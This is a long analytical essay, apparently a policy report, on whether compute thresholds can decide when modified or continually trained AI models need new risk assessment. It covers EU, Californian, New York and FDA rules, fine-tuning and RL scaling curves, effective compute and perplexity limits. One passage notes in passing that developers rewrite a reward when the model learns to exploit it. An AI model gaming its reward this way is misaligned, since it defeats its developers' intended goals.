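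The earlier proposal also had a cumulative test that made an outsider the provider if the original compute and the modification together exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP. The final guidelines have no such test for modifiers. If a company adds 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴, the total exceeds the systemic-risk threshold, but the modification is only 22% of the original compute. Based on compute alone, the company isn't a provider, and the original developer's compute count doesn't change.

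Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) identifies two further gaps. The guidelines don't specify whether one company's successive modifications add up towards the one-third threshold, so Orrick advises modifiers to keep a running total in case they do. The guidelines also don't assign responsibility for a modification below the threshold. By implication, the original provider is responsible, but it may never learn of the modification because the Act doesn't require modifiers to report. Orrick suggests contracts with reporting duties and audit rights. These are hard to combine with open-source releases, since extra conditions on modifying a model can disqualify the provider from the Act's open-source exemptions.

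### The case for a third and the case against

The Commission counts compute for practical reasons. It considers a precise list of capabilities infeasible, and many of the companies that have to check whether the Act covers them are small. Training compute combines model size and the amount of data in one number that a provider can estimate without running a test. A Commission spokesperson told The Stack that companies should find it fairly easy to work out whether the criterion covers their models.

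The Commission bases the one-third figure on its expectation that a model modified with that much compute would "display a significant change", and offers no measurements to support it. It concedes that few current modifications would meet the threshold. The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents the high threshold as a way to spare most companies that fine-tune models from providers' obligations.

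That aim is sensible for deciding who should write the documentation, because a low threshold would turn thousands of businesses into providers for adapting a model to their own customer records. The rule is harder to defend as a guide to risk. The Commission justifies new duties above the threshold partly because the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change systemic risk, which suggests that the provider can foresee the effects of smaller ones. But evaluators could not fully explore even the 1% allowance in Anthropic's first policy, and the Commission's is 33 times as large.

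*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, puts post-training at about 20% of the compute budget for R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. If pretraining took the rest, post-training used a quarter as much compute as pretraining, so an outside company could have turned the same base model into a reasoning model without reaching a third of the pretraining compute. Experiments with small training sets have changed models' performance using far less compute.

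Erben and colleagues defend compute thresholds as a way to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They advise against using them to track particular levels of capability over time, because better methods keep lowering the compute that a given capability requires. They propose raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP so that regulators can concentrate on fewer models. They also warn that continuous training makes the idea of a distinct "training run" ambiguous. Their position counts against using a compute threshold to detect change within a single model, since even they would use thresholds mainly to rank models against one another.

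A companion study, *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), found no objective line at which a modified model becomes a new one. It considers compute, cost and the amount of data usable as proxies only after experiments have shown that they predict changes in behaviour. A regulator would vary the amount of one type of modification across several models, measure how much each model's capabilities changed, and set a threshold only if the amount predicted the change. The result would apply only to that type of modification. The direction of the change also matters, because adding a skill is much harder than removing one. The Commission set its figure without publishing experiments of this kind.

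Pacchiardi and colleagues would rather measure behaviour directly, by scoring the original and modified models on four broad cognitive abilities and adding up the absolute differences. They prefer a sum to the largest single difference because successive changes in the same direction then accumulate, which suits a model that changes in many small steps. But they intend the measure to ignore a model that has improved at only a few specific tasks. A reassessment trigger should catch such improvements, since a model could become much better at breaking into networks while its four broad scores barely moved. Their alternative, which compares the two models' answers question by question, would make a better trigger because it can focus on one dangerous field.

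### The Code of Practice

The safety commitments in the EU's voluntary Code of Practice apply only to models with systemic risk. Under Measure 1.2 of its *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies choose their own trigger points for short automated checks. They may base these on training compute, but they have to describe and justify them in a safety framework submitted to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body. For example, a company could commit to a check after every 10²³ FLOP of further training, and the AI Office could ask why it chose that number. If a check gives worrying results, the company has to widen the assessment or begin a full one.

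Measure 7.6 governs the full assessment. A signatory must update its Model Report, the document that justifies releasing the model, when it has reasonable grounds to believe this justification has been materially undermined. One example is a material change in the model's capabilities, such as through further post-training. OpenAI wrote its 2026 framework to meet this requirement. If a signatory makes such a change deliberately, it must complete the assessment and the new report before the change reaches the market. Signatories must also update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model hasn't changed.

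If a company updates a covered model every day, each update is deliberate, so any that materially changes capabilities has to wait for a full assessment. The company can't run a full assessment every day, so it needs quick tests to decide which updates require one, which makes the rule circular in the same way as OpenAI's. The Code handles accumulation better, though, because each update has to be consistent with the justification in the last report. A hundred small improvements that together undermine that justification require a new one, even if no version differed noticeably from the previous day's. A company that compares each version only with its predecessor would miss this, and would arguably be in breach.

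The six-month deadline limits how long such a mistake can last. At the relative pace of the worked example, training between reports uses about 1.2% as much compute as pretraining did. The exception for unchanged models does not apply to a company that retrains its model every day.

Some companies will find it easier to keep training internally and, every few weeks, freeze a version, assess it and release it. They lose much of the speed that makes continual training attractive, which is presumably why a company would be tempted to classify its daily updates as immaterial.

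### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total explicitly includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The 70-billion-parameter model would need about 610 years of its daily training to get there. (President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the same number for its reporting rule but left unclear whether fine-tuning counted. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.)

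As in the EU, the compute threshold determines whether the law applies. A separate rule covers updates and has no numerical threshold. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments in the report. The law doesn't define "substantially modified", but it requires these large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial enough to require a report.

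This lets a developer set a trigger in FLOP or tokens. Outsiders can also check the developer's conduct against its published rule, since ignoring the rule would break a public commitment. But a vague rule satisfies the requirement almost as well as a precise one, and developers have little reason to volunteer a number. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found capability thresholds in every policy in its original 2024 survey, so most developers will probably define "substantial" by capability too.

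SB 53 also requires large developers to assess the risks of using their models internally and to send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. This requirement covers models that keep training without a public release, which the rule on modified versions does not.

New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025. That version covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. It also covered cheaper models distilled from them, and so addressed a method of improvement that the Commission's count largely leaves out. It required large developers to review their safety protocols every year to account for changes in their models' capabilities. The governor signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that bring it much closer to California's law, and it takes effect in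 January 2027. Neither state requires the developer of a covered model to test it again after a given amount of further training.

### Changes approved in advance

Regulators of narrower products have taken another approach, in which the developer describes future changes before making them. The AI Act does this for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. These systems need a conformity assessment, which checks them against the Act's requirements, and they need a new one after any "substantial modification". Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after release don't count as substantial if the provider specified them in advance and the original assessment and technical documentation covered them.

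Under the AI Act, the amount of training does not determine whether a system needs a new assessment. A system can learn from millions of examples without one if its behaviour stays within the plan, while a small unplanned change can require one if it affects compliance. A change of purpose can also require one, even without any training. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, gives the example of a system designed for an ordinary use and then repurposed for a high-risk one.

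The US Food and Drug Administration has a more detailed version of this idea for medical devices. In 2022, Congress authorized it to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. Under the agency's guidance, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, and test and release each change, and assesses the benefits and risks. If the agency accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

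The plan for a program that looks for tumours in chest scans might allow retraining on images from new types of scanner, provided that each version finds at least as many tumours in a fixed set of test images as before and raises no more false alarms. A version that fails the test stays off the market. Extending the program to a different disease would fall outside the plan and normally need a new application, however little training it took.

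Such a plan works because a tumour detector performs one task, and the manufacturer can specify what doing it well means. A general-purpose model has no comparable list of uses, and the dangerous change may be in a skill nobody thought to include. Limiting changes by the amount of training would avoid the need for a list, but Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that can bound how much a given amount of fine-tuning will change a model's behaviour, and they doubt that anyone will develop one soon. There is no general way in deep learning to predict the effect of new data before seeing it.

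A developer could still use part of the medical approach under the Code of Practice. The developer's Model Report must name foreseeable conditions under which the case for releasing the model would no longer hold, and if one of them occurs, that is a ground for updating the report under Measure 7.6. The developer could list maximum scores on tests for biology, hacking and other dangerous skills, and continue routine training as long as every new version stays below them. It could add a limit on accumulated fine-tuning compute for skills the tests don't cover, although neither the Code nor the Commission's guidelines indicate how large that limit should be.

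## Scaling curves for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

To set such a limit, a developer would need to know how much a model improves with each unit of further training. Researchers have measured this many times, and their results are the best evidence for compute triggers. As long as a developer keeps the same recipe (the training method, settings, data and reward), performance usually follows a smooth curve, and the early part of the curve often predicts the later part.

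### Power laws and sigmoids

Researchers mostly fit one of two curves. A power law describes the loss, L:

L = E + k/C^a

Here C is the compute, E is the loss that would remain after unlimited training, and k and a are constants that researchers fit to measurements. The same form works with tokens in place of compute. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives the exponents that Kaplan and colleagues found in pretraining as 0.050 for compute and 0.095 for tokens, for curves without the E term. At an exponent of 0.05, each doubling of compute multiplies the loss by 2^−0.05, or 0.966, which is a 3.4% reduction. Each doubling requires twice as much additional compute as the one before.

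On this curve, routine training after release lowers the loss very little. For the 70-billion-parameter model from the worked example, 150 days of such training would lower the loss by about 0.09%, if the new text resembles the old. Doubling the tokens, which would take decades, would lower it by 6.4%.

RL needs a different curve because developers usually measure it by the pass rate, the share of problems that the model solves, which can't exceed 100%. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, use a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off:

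R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the pass rate, R₀ is its starting value, and A is its ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. For their longest run, the fit gave a C_mid of 10,909 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) and a B of 1.70. The table compares five doublings of compute on that curve with five on a power law with an exponent of 0.05 and a starting loss of 3.

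| Doubling | Power law: fall in loss | Sigmoid: GPU-hours | Sigmoid: share of total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.102 | 3,125 to 6,250 | 17% |
| Second | 0.099 | 6,250 to 12,500 | 28% |
| Third | 0.095 | 12,500 to 25,000 | 25% |
| Fourth | 0.092 | 25,000 to 50,000 | 13% |
| Fifth | 0.089 | 50,000 to 100,000 | 5% |

A trigger that fires at fixed intervals of compute suits neither curve. With 10,000 GPU-hour intervals on the sigmoid, training from 5,000 to 15,000 GPU-hours brings 42% of the total gain, while training from 90,000 to 100,000 brings 0.4%. A trigger at every doubling, like the one in OpenAI's first framework, does better, but it would have to track doublings of RL compute. Khatri and colleagues put the RL training of DeepSeek's R1-Zero at 3.75% of its pretraining compute, so RL compute can double many times before a model's total compute changes noticeably.

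### Early work on fine-tuning

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, asked how much a model's earlier training is worth when it moves to a new kind of data. They trained models of many sizes on Python code, some from scratch and some after pretraining on ordinary text, and varied the amount of Python over several orders of magnitude. For each pretrained model they worked out how much additional Python a model of the same size would have needed to do equally well from scratch. They called this the effective data transferred, D_T, and found that

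D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

where D_F is the amount of fine-tuning data and N the number of parameters. In one case, a model with 40 million parameters fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python. Its pretraining on text was worth roughly 1,000 times that much additional Python.

Under the formula, the value of the same Python data depends on the starting model, so a token count needs context. For models pretrained on text, β was 0.38 and α was 0.18, so making the model ten times larger had about the same effect as a hundredfold increase in fine-tuning data. When the pretraining mix included other programming languages, α fell to 0.096 and k rose elevenfold. The formula held only when fine-tuning data was scarce. With plentiful data, small pretrained models did worse than models trained from scratch, which Hernandez and colleagues called ossification. They fine-tuned only on Python and did not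 test RL.

In *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models of 1 to 16 billion parameters on two practical tasks, translation and summarization, using up to about 20 million examples. They varied model size, the amount of pretraining and the amount of fine-tuning data, and compared updating all the weights with two methods that train far fewer parameters, one of them low-rank adapters. Loss again followed a power law in the amount of fine-tuning data. A combined formula, in which model size or pretraining data multiplies the effect of fine-tuning data, predicted most of the results they had held back from the fit.

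However, the exponents differed so much between tasks that Zhang and colleagues could not say which method was best in general. Their predictions were also inaccurate for the 16-billion-parameter English–Chinese model, whose pretraining had been unstable.

### 400,000 GPU-hours of RL

The study by Khatri and colleagues, which used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, is the most thorough test of whether RL for language models is predictable. Most experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems. In the standard setting, each update covered 48 problems with 16 attempts at each, and a program checked the answers. The researchers measured the pass rate every 100 steps on 1,000 problems kept out of training. They fitted their curves to these measurements, usually leaving out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when the pass rate rose quickly and less regularly.

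They first tested individual design choices in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours and combined the best ones into a recipe called ScaleRL. Next, they reversed one choice at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours and checked whether results from the first 8,000 GPU-hours predicted the rest. Finally, they scaled the recipe up.

In the longest run, the sigmoid fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely matched the results up to 100,000. It predicted a ceiling of 64.5%, and the pass rate levelled off near 65%. A power law fitted to the same measurements predicted a ceiling of 100%, which dropped to 74% when the researchers left out the measurements before 5,000 GPU-hours. The sigmoid's ceiling stayed at 64.5% either way. For a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, a curve fitted to 16,000 GPU-hours predicted the results up to 45,000. Three independent runs of the standard recipe gave ceilings within 1.5 percentage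 points of one another.

These are impressive results for a method as erratic as RL, and they suggest a way to use compute in a trigger. A developer who had fitted such a curve could calculate how much more training compute would raise the pass rate by, say, five points, and schedule a reassessment for when the model had received that much.

The predictions worked only for stable recipes. The researchers' initial baseline broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours, as more and more of the model's answers ran past the length limit. A recipe based on DeepSeek's became unstable after 6,000. In both cases the compute count kept rising while the model stopped improving or got worse.

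### Speed and ceiling

Some design choices changed how quickly the model approached its ceiling and others moved the ceiling itself. How the researchers averaged the loss over answers, how they normalized the rewards and whether they penalized long answers mostly affected the speed. So did letting the model generate new attempts while the updates were still running, which reduced the time that processors stood idle. (That gain comes partly from measuring compute in GPU-hours. A FLOP count ignores idle processors, so it would show less of an improvement.)

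The ceiling depended on the loss function, the batch size, the length of the answers and the size of the model. Scout, the larger model, had a fitted ceiling of 71% and overtook the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute. In the early experiments, computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. By comparison, the last 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run added at most about 3 percentage points, according to its fitted curve. The precision fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model once the rest of the ScaleRL recipe was in place, so the effect of a single change depends on the other training choices.

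Changing a single setting, such as the maximum answer length, can shift a curve considerably. With a limit of about 14,000 tokens, the fitted ceiling was 61% and C_mid was 2,542 GPU-hours. With 32,000 tokens, the ceiling was 64.5% and C_mid was 11,272 GPU-hours. According to the fitted curves, the first run had achieved 70% of its eventual gain after 4,000 GPU-hours, and the second had achieved 12%. A developer who had calibrated a trigger on the first run would have wrongly concluded that most of the second run's improvement was over by then.

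### Results from 2026

Newer studies have extended these curves to other settings and found more of their limits. Shen and colleagues trained chess models with RL, starting from 36 combinations of model size and pretraining. Most runs stopped well before levelling off, so they replaced the sigmoid with a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold increase in RL compute adds the same number of points. The line was steeper for models with more pretraining. When they repeated the experiment with a language model trained on mathematics, a model with more pretraining again improved faster under RL.

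So even with a fixed RL recipe, the capability gained per unit of compute can vary. If a developer continues pretraining a model and then resumes RL, the same amount of RL compute may improve the model more than it did before. Further pretraining, however, can add less when a model has already been heavily pretrained. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) finds diminishing returns when developers adapt such models to code and mathematics. It suggests that earlier fine-tuning studies missed this because they used too few tokens.

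In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how well the curves predict results later in training. They trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 48,000 mathematics problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted both the sigmoid and the logarithmic curve to the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, nearly twice the compute. The curves predicted later results well for mathematics but much less reliably for coding and planning.

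Adding the coding problems also changed the shape of the curve. The mathematics-only run stayed close to the logarithmic line, while the mixed run levelled off like a sigmoid. At step 200 the two fits were often nearly indistinguishable, so a developer setting a trigger at that point could not have known which one to use. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) reports a similar problem in training models to look several steps ahead. Runs far from saturation gave a good estimate of the lowest plausible ceiling but a poor estimate of the highest, which is the one that matters for safety.

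Predictions have held over a longer range in continued pretraining. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) fits a formula for how well models predict long documents. The formula stayed accurate for a larger model up to about 100 billion tokens, more than eight times the largest budget used in the fit. At the worked example's pace, that many tokens would take over three months of daily training.

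Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) extrapolated further still in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, though they studied agents playing two video games rather than language models. They fitted curves to runs of up to 10¹⁷ FLOP and predicted the results at a hundred times that compute. The agents fell short of the prediction by the equivalent of 11 percentage points in win rate against another agent. The extrapolation worked only after the researchers converted the scores into Elo ratings, the relative measure used in chess. The raw game score extrapolated badly in both games, and in one of them it didn't fit the curve even within the range of the data.

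The checks on language-model RL cover at most a threefold increase in compute, and developers make larger increases than that. According to Khatri and colleagues, OpenAI increased RL compute more than tenfold between its reasoning models o1 and o3. Toby Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* estimates from OpenAI's benchmark data that it takes about 10,000 times more RL compute to match the gain from using 100 times more compute when the model is run. If that is right, a count of training FLOP will rise enormously for modest gains, while users can get comparable gains without changing the count by letting the same model think for longer.

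### A new recipe starts a new curve

All these curves describe what happens when a developer does more of the same training, but developers who keep training a model usually change how they train it. They add data when users find a weakness, rewrite the reward when the model learns to exploit it, and adopt better methods when someone publishes them. Each change can start a new curve with its own rate of improvement and ceiling, and the compute already spent is a poor guide to where the model is on that curve.

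The kind of data matters even when the training method stays the same. *The Data Efficiency Frontier of Financial Foundation Models* (2025) continued pretraining on company filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission and found that loss fell along a very shallow power law. It attributes this to repetition in the filings, which follow the same conventions and reuse the same terms every year. A few hundred million tokens of less repetitive text could change a model much more.

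Repeating training examples causes a different problem. *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval* (2026) studies fine-tuning for document search and points out that existing formulas in that field assume the model trains on each example once. In practice, developers go over a small set several times, and the compute count keeps rising even after the model begins to overfit, which means it gets better on the training examples and worse on new ones.

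*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) trained models to plan trips using software tools. Larger models did better under every reward tested, but how much better depended on the reward.

Some of this variation is predictable. *Perplexity-Aware Data Scaling Law* (2025) describes fitted laws that include the proportions of different kinds of data in the mix. A developer could use these to adjust a trigger when the proportions of familiar kinds of data change, but not when the mix includes a kind nobody has measured yet. A simpler rule seems better for that case. If the reward, the method or the type of data changes, the developer discards the old curve and runs at least a short set of tests, whatever the compute count. It is hard to decide which changes are large enough to trigger this rule. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, for example, coding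 problems made up less than a tenth of the new mix.

### From training score to danger test

Suppose that the recipe never changes and the training curve is perfectly smooth. The score on a dangerous-capability test can still jump.

One reason is arithmetic. A cyberattack may take many steps, and a single error can ruin it. If a model has to get 20 steps right in a row and has an 80% chance at each, it completes the whole task about 1% of the time. At 90% per step it succeeds 12% of the time, and at 95%, 36%. A steady improvement of 15 percentage points in the skill that the training measures has made the attack about 30 times more likely to succeed. (This assumes that the steps are independent and that the model can't recover from a mistake. Models that notice and fix their errors would improve less abruptly.)

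A test with many tasks of varying difficulty will smooth out such jumps, because the model masters the tasks at different times. Shen and colleagues got orderly curves this way, even though their chess puzzles gave no credit for a partly correct solution. A test with a few tasks of similar difficulty doesn't smooth out the jumps, and neither does a policy based only on whether a score is above a threshold.

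Averages can also hide changes in what a model can do. In Craftax, one of the two games that Zheng and colleagues studied, agents first learned to fight enemies. Between 10¹⁴ and 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, they learned to enter the dungeon and largely stopped fighting, although Elo ratings rose predictably over the wider range of compute. The researchers doubt that one scaling law could cover every RL environment.

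*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) finds the same kind of mismatch in language models. Validation loss can follow a smooth power law while accuracy on individual tasks rises, stays flat or falls, and no single family of curves fits all the tasks. Forecasting accuracy with a trained neural network reduces the average error across 66 tasks from 3.56% to 1.99%, so individual test scores are somewhat predictable. But the forecasts use the model's earlier accuracy on the task, so a developer could only forecast a dangerous capability this way by testing for it regularly, and a compute trigger is supposed to limit the expense of that testing.

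The mismatch can also produce false alarms. In their small-batch runs, Khatri and colleagues saw scores on separate benchmarks stagnate while the pass rate on held-out training problems kept rising. RL can also make a model more reliable without widening the range of problems it can solve. After RL, Shen and colleagues' larger chess models solved more puzzles at the first attempt but hardly any more when given 16 attempts, and Cheng and colleagues often found that models given 1,024 attempts solved fewer problems after RL than before. An evaluator who lets a model try many times, as a patient attacker would, might find no new capabilities after a long stretch of apparently successful training.

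Gains can also appear outside the training domain. After RL on mathematics alone, the Qwen model's first-attempt success on BoxNet, an unrelated reasoning task, rose from 3.8% to 9.9%. The same training lowered first-attempt success on BoxNet for Gemma, a Google model. Both models trained on the same problems for the same number of steps, so a trigger based on step counts would have treated them alike.

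## Expressing post-training gains as effective compute

Effective compute is meant to avoid this problem by starting from how well a model performs after an update rather than how much training the update took.

### Reading a multiple off a curve

*The least understood driver of AI progress*, from the research group Epoch AI, explains the idea with a graph of capability against training compute. For any one training method, capability rises with compute along a line. A better method shifts the line to the left because a model needs less compute to reach a given score, and the size of the shift is the gain in efficiency.

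To use this in practice, a developer trains several models on the reference recipe with different amounts of compute, tests them all and fits a curve to the scores. It then tests the updated model and finds the point on the curve with the same score. If the reference recipe would need C to match the model before the update and C′ to match it afterwards, the update is worth a multiple of C′/C. When each tenfold increase in compute adds b points to the score, an update that adds Δ points is worth

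C′/C = 10^(Δ/b)

Suppose the 1,000 examples in the worked example are solved mathematics problems, and the developer tests the 70-billion-parameter model before and after training on them. The scores here are invented.

| Test | Points per tenfold increase in compute | Points gained from the update | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 15 | 12 | 6.3x |
| General knowledge | 10 | 1 | 1.3x |
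| Laboratory biology | 8 | 0 | 1x |
| Average of the three | 11 | 4.3 | 2.5x |

On the mathematics test, the reference recipe would need about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the updated model, although the update used only 1.05 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. A 4x trigger fires if the developer chose the mathematics test, but not if it chose either of the other tests or the average.

The multiple is also very sensitive to the fitted slope, because the slope is in the exponent. If ten times the compute adds 20 points in mathematics, the same update equals just under 4x the compute, but if it adds only 10 points, the update equals 16x. Developers will often have to guess at this part of the curve, because the updated model may score higher than any reference model they have trained.

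### The first survey of post-training gains

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) gives the first systematic estimate of this kind for post-training. It calls C′/C the compute-equivalent gain and surveys five kinds of improvement: better prompts, scaffolding, better fine-tuning data, teaching a model to use tools, and choosing among several attempted answers.

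The estimates come from published results in which an improved model beat a bigger one, rather than from new experiments. For example, Toolformer is a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It outscored GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain was more than 20x. On question answering, Toolformer beat a different model that had used only seven times as much compute.

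Most of the improvements raised performance on at least one benchmark as much as increasing training compute by more than 5x would, and many were equivalent to an increase of more than 20x. The fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. The last column below converts the fine-tuning compute into days of routine training for the 70-billion-parameter model.

| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | Share of training compute | Days of routine training |
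|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use several tools (Toolformer) | Over 20x on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | 15 |
| Fine-tuning to use a web browser (WebGPT) | Over 13x on question answering | 0.01% | 1.5 |
| Fine-tuning a small model on a larger model's explanations | About 10x on a range of tests | 2.5% | 375 |
| Fine-tuning on cleaned scientific text | About 5x in science and engineering, over 67x in mathematics | 10% | 1,500 |
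| Training on human instructions and preferences (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900x at following instructions, none on many language tests | 0.31% | 47 |
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | Over 9x on many tests | 0 | 0 |

The six gains rank very differently by size than by the compute they required. A raw compute threshold of 1% would have missed four of them, including the largest.

Some of the improvements would not appear in any log of the model's own training. In one case, a separate model rated 100 attempted solutions to each mathematics problem and picked the best, which was worth over 26x. Training the separate model cost about 0.05% of the original compute, and the main model's weights didn't change. (The price came later, since each answer then cost 200 times as much to produce.)

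Davidson and colleagues don't have high confidence in any single figure, and they warn that a gain of 5x on one benchmark doesn't make a model as useful overall as five times the compute would. Their definition assumes that the reference model used its compute efficiently, but GPT-3 trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter, which later research found inefficient. A model trained more efficiently could have matched GPT-3 with less compute, so "over 20x" may not be a minimum.

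The gains also depend on the size of the model. Step-by-step prompting, for example, usually helps larger models more. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* separates methods whose benefit depends on scale from methods that help at every size, such as layer normalization, which keeps a network's internal values in a steady range. A developer who measures a multiple on a small model can't assume that a large one will gain as much.

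### Reasoning training and later estimates

The survey predates reasoning models, which learn through RL to write a long chain of thought before answering. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that GPT-4o, a non-reasoning OpenAI model, would have needed around 10x as much pretraining compute to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on three tests of difficult science and mathematics.

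OpenAI has not published o1's training compute, but DeepSeek's R1, which scored about as well, can serve as a comparison. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* estimates that R1's reasoning training used 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about 20% of its base model's pretraining compute. If the share was similar for o1, total FLOP rose 1.2x while effective compute on those tests rose about 10x. A 4x trigger on effective compute would have fired, as would OpenAI's original 2x rule, but raw compute would have stayed well below a 2x trigger. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* argues more generally that stages of training turn compute into capability at different rates, so a single total of FLOP can mislead.

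However, the 10x gain over GPT-4o combines the effect of training with the effect of the extra compute a reasoning model uses on every question. Science and mathematics are also where long chains of thought help most.

Estimates of progress across all training methods can vary widely depending on how progress is measured. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates that roughly agree that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every six to eight months, or falls by a factor of three to four a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reaches a much higher figure by using a broad index of benchmarks and finding the model that has reached each score with the least compute so far. With raw compute held constant, a developer that improved at 3x a year would trigger a 4x rule after 15 months, while one that improved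 at 60x a year would trigger it after four months.

Combining many benchmarks reduces the dependence on any single one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a study by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, uses overlapping test results to place models and benchmarks on one numerical scale, so that even models that never took the same tests can be compared. This method is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Capabilities index* describes how to add data on training compute and then distinguish gains due to more compute from those due to better software. A broad index gives a steadier figure, but like the average in the mathematics example, it will dilute a large gain in one dangerous skill, so a developer would need a separate scale for each area of risk.

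### A capability test in different units

A trigger on effective compute could have caught most of the updates in Davidson and colleagues' survey, but only if someone had first tested each updated model, because training logs don't record C′. The developer has to run a capability test and convert the result into compute, so this trigger can't avoid the expense of testing the way a count of steps or FLOP could.

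Multiplying additional FLOP by a conversion factor from an earlier test doesn't solve this. If 20% more compute brought a 10x gain in the first round of reasoning training, the same factor would predict another 10x from the next 20%, but RL curves flatten long before that.

A 12-point rise means different things on different tests, but a gain as large as six times the compute would produce can be compared across them. Converting gains to effective compute also lets a developer state a safety margin in one unit, as Anthropic tried to do with its 6x gap. To assess a specific danger, though, the developer has to run the relevant test anyway. If it knows what score would be worrying, it can set the threshold there and avoid the uncertainty in the curve. The compute figure is more useful when nobody knows what score would be worrying and the developer only wants to know whether the model has changed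 a lot.

### Perplexity as a shared yardstick

In late 2026 the two largest American developers disagreed in public over perplexity, which seems to offer a solution. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token of text. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Its logarithm is the loss, and a developer can measure it by running the model over a fixed set of unseen documents, without writing tests of specific skills.

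On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers use perplexity to compare models and set shared safety standards. He wants "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" that developers would not cross until they had reached agreed milestones in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Eight days later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea, calling on laboratories to agree on limits and to require safeguards before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

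*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports OpenAI's log-perplexity figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.7 but does not know what they will be. The best argument for the measure is that nobody has to guess in advance which dangerous skill will emerge.

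Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the lead author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but objects to basing a limit on it, mainly because it doesn't reflect RL. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures, which use Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. The two companies' losses are not comparable because the companies measured them on different text and in different units.

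| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3. The first two rows also include GPT-4o and o1, which Epoch AI compared. The step from GPT-4o to o1 was equivalent to about ten times the compute when measured by science and mathematics tests, but showed no gain in pretraining loss.

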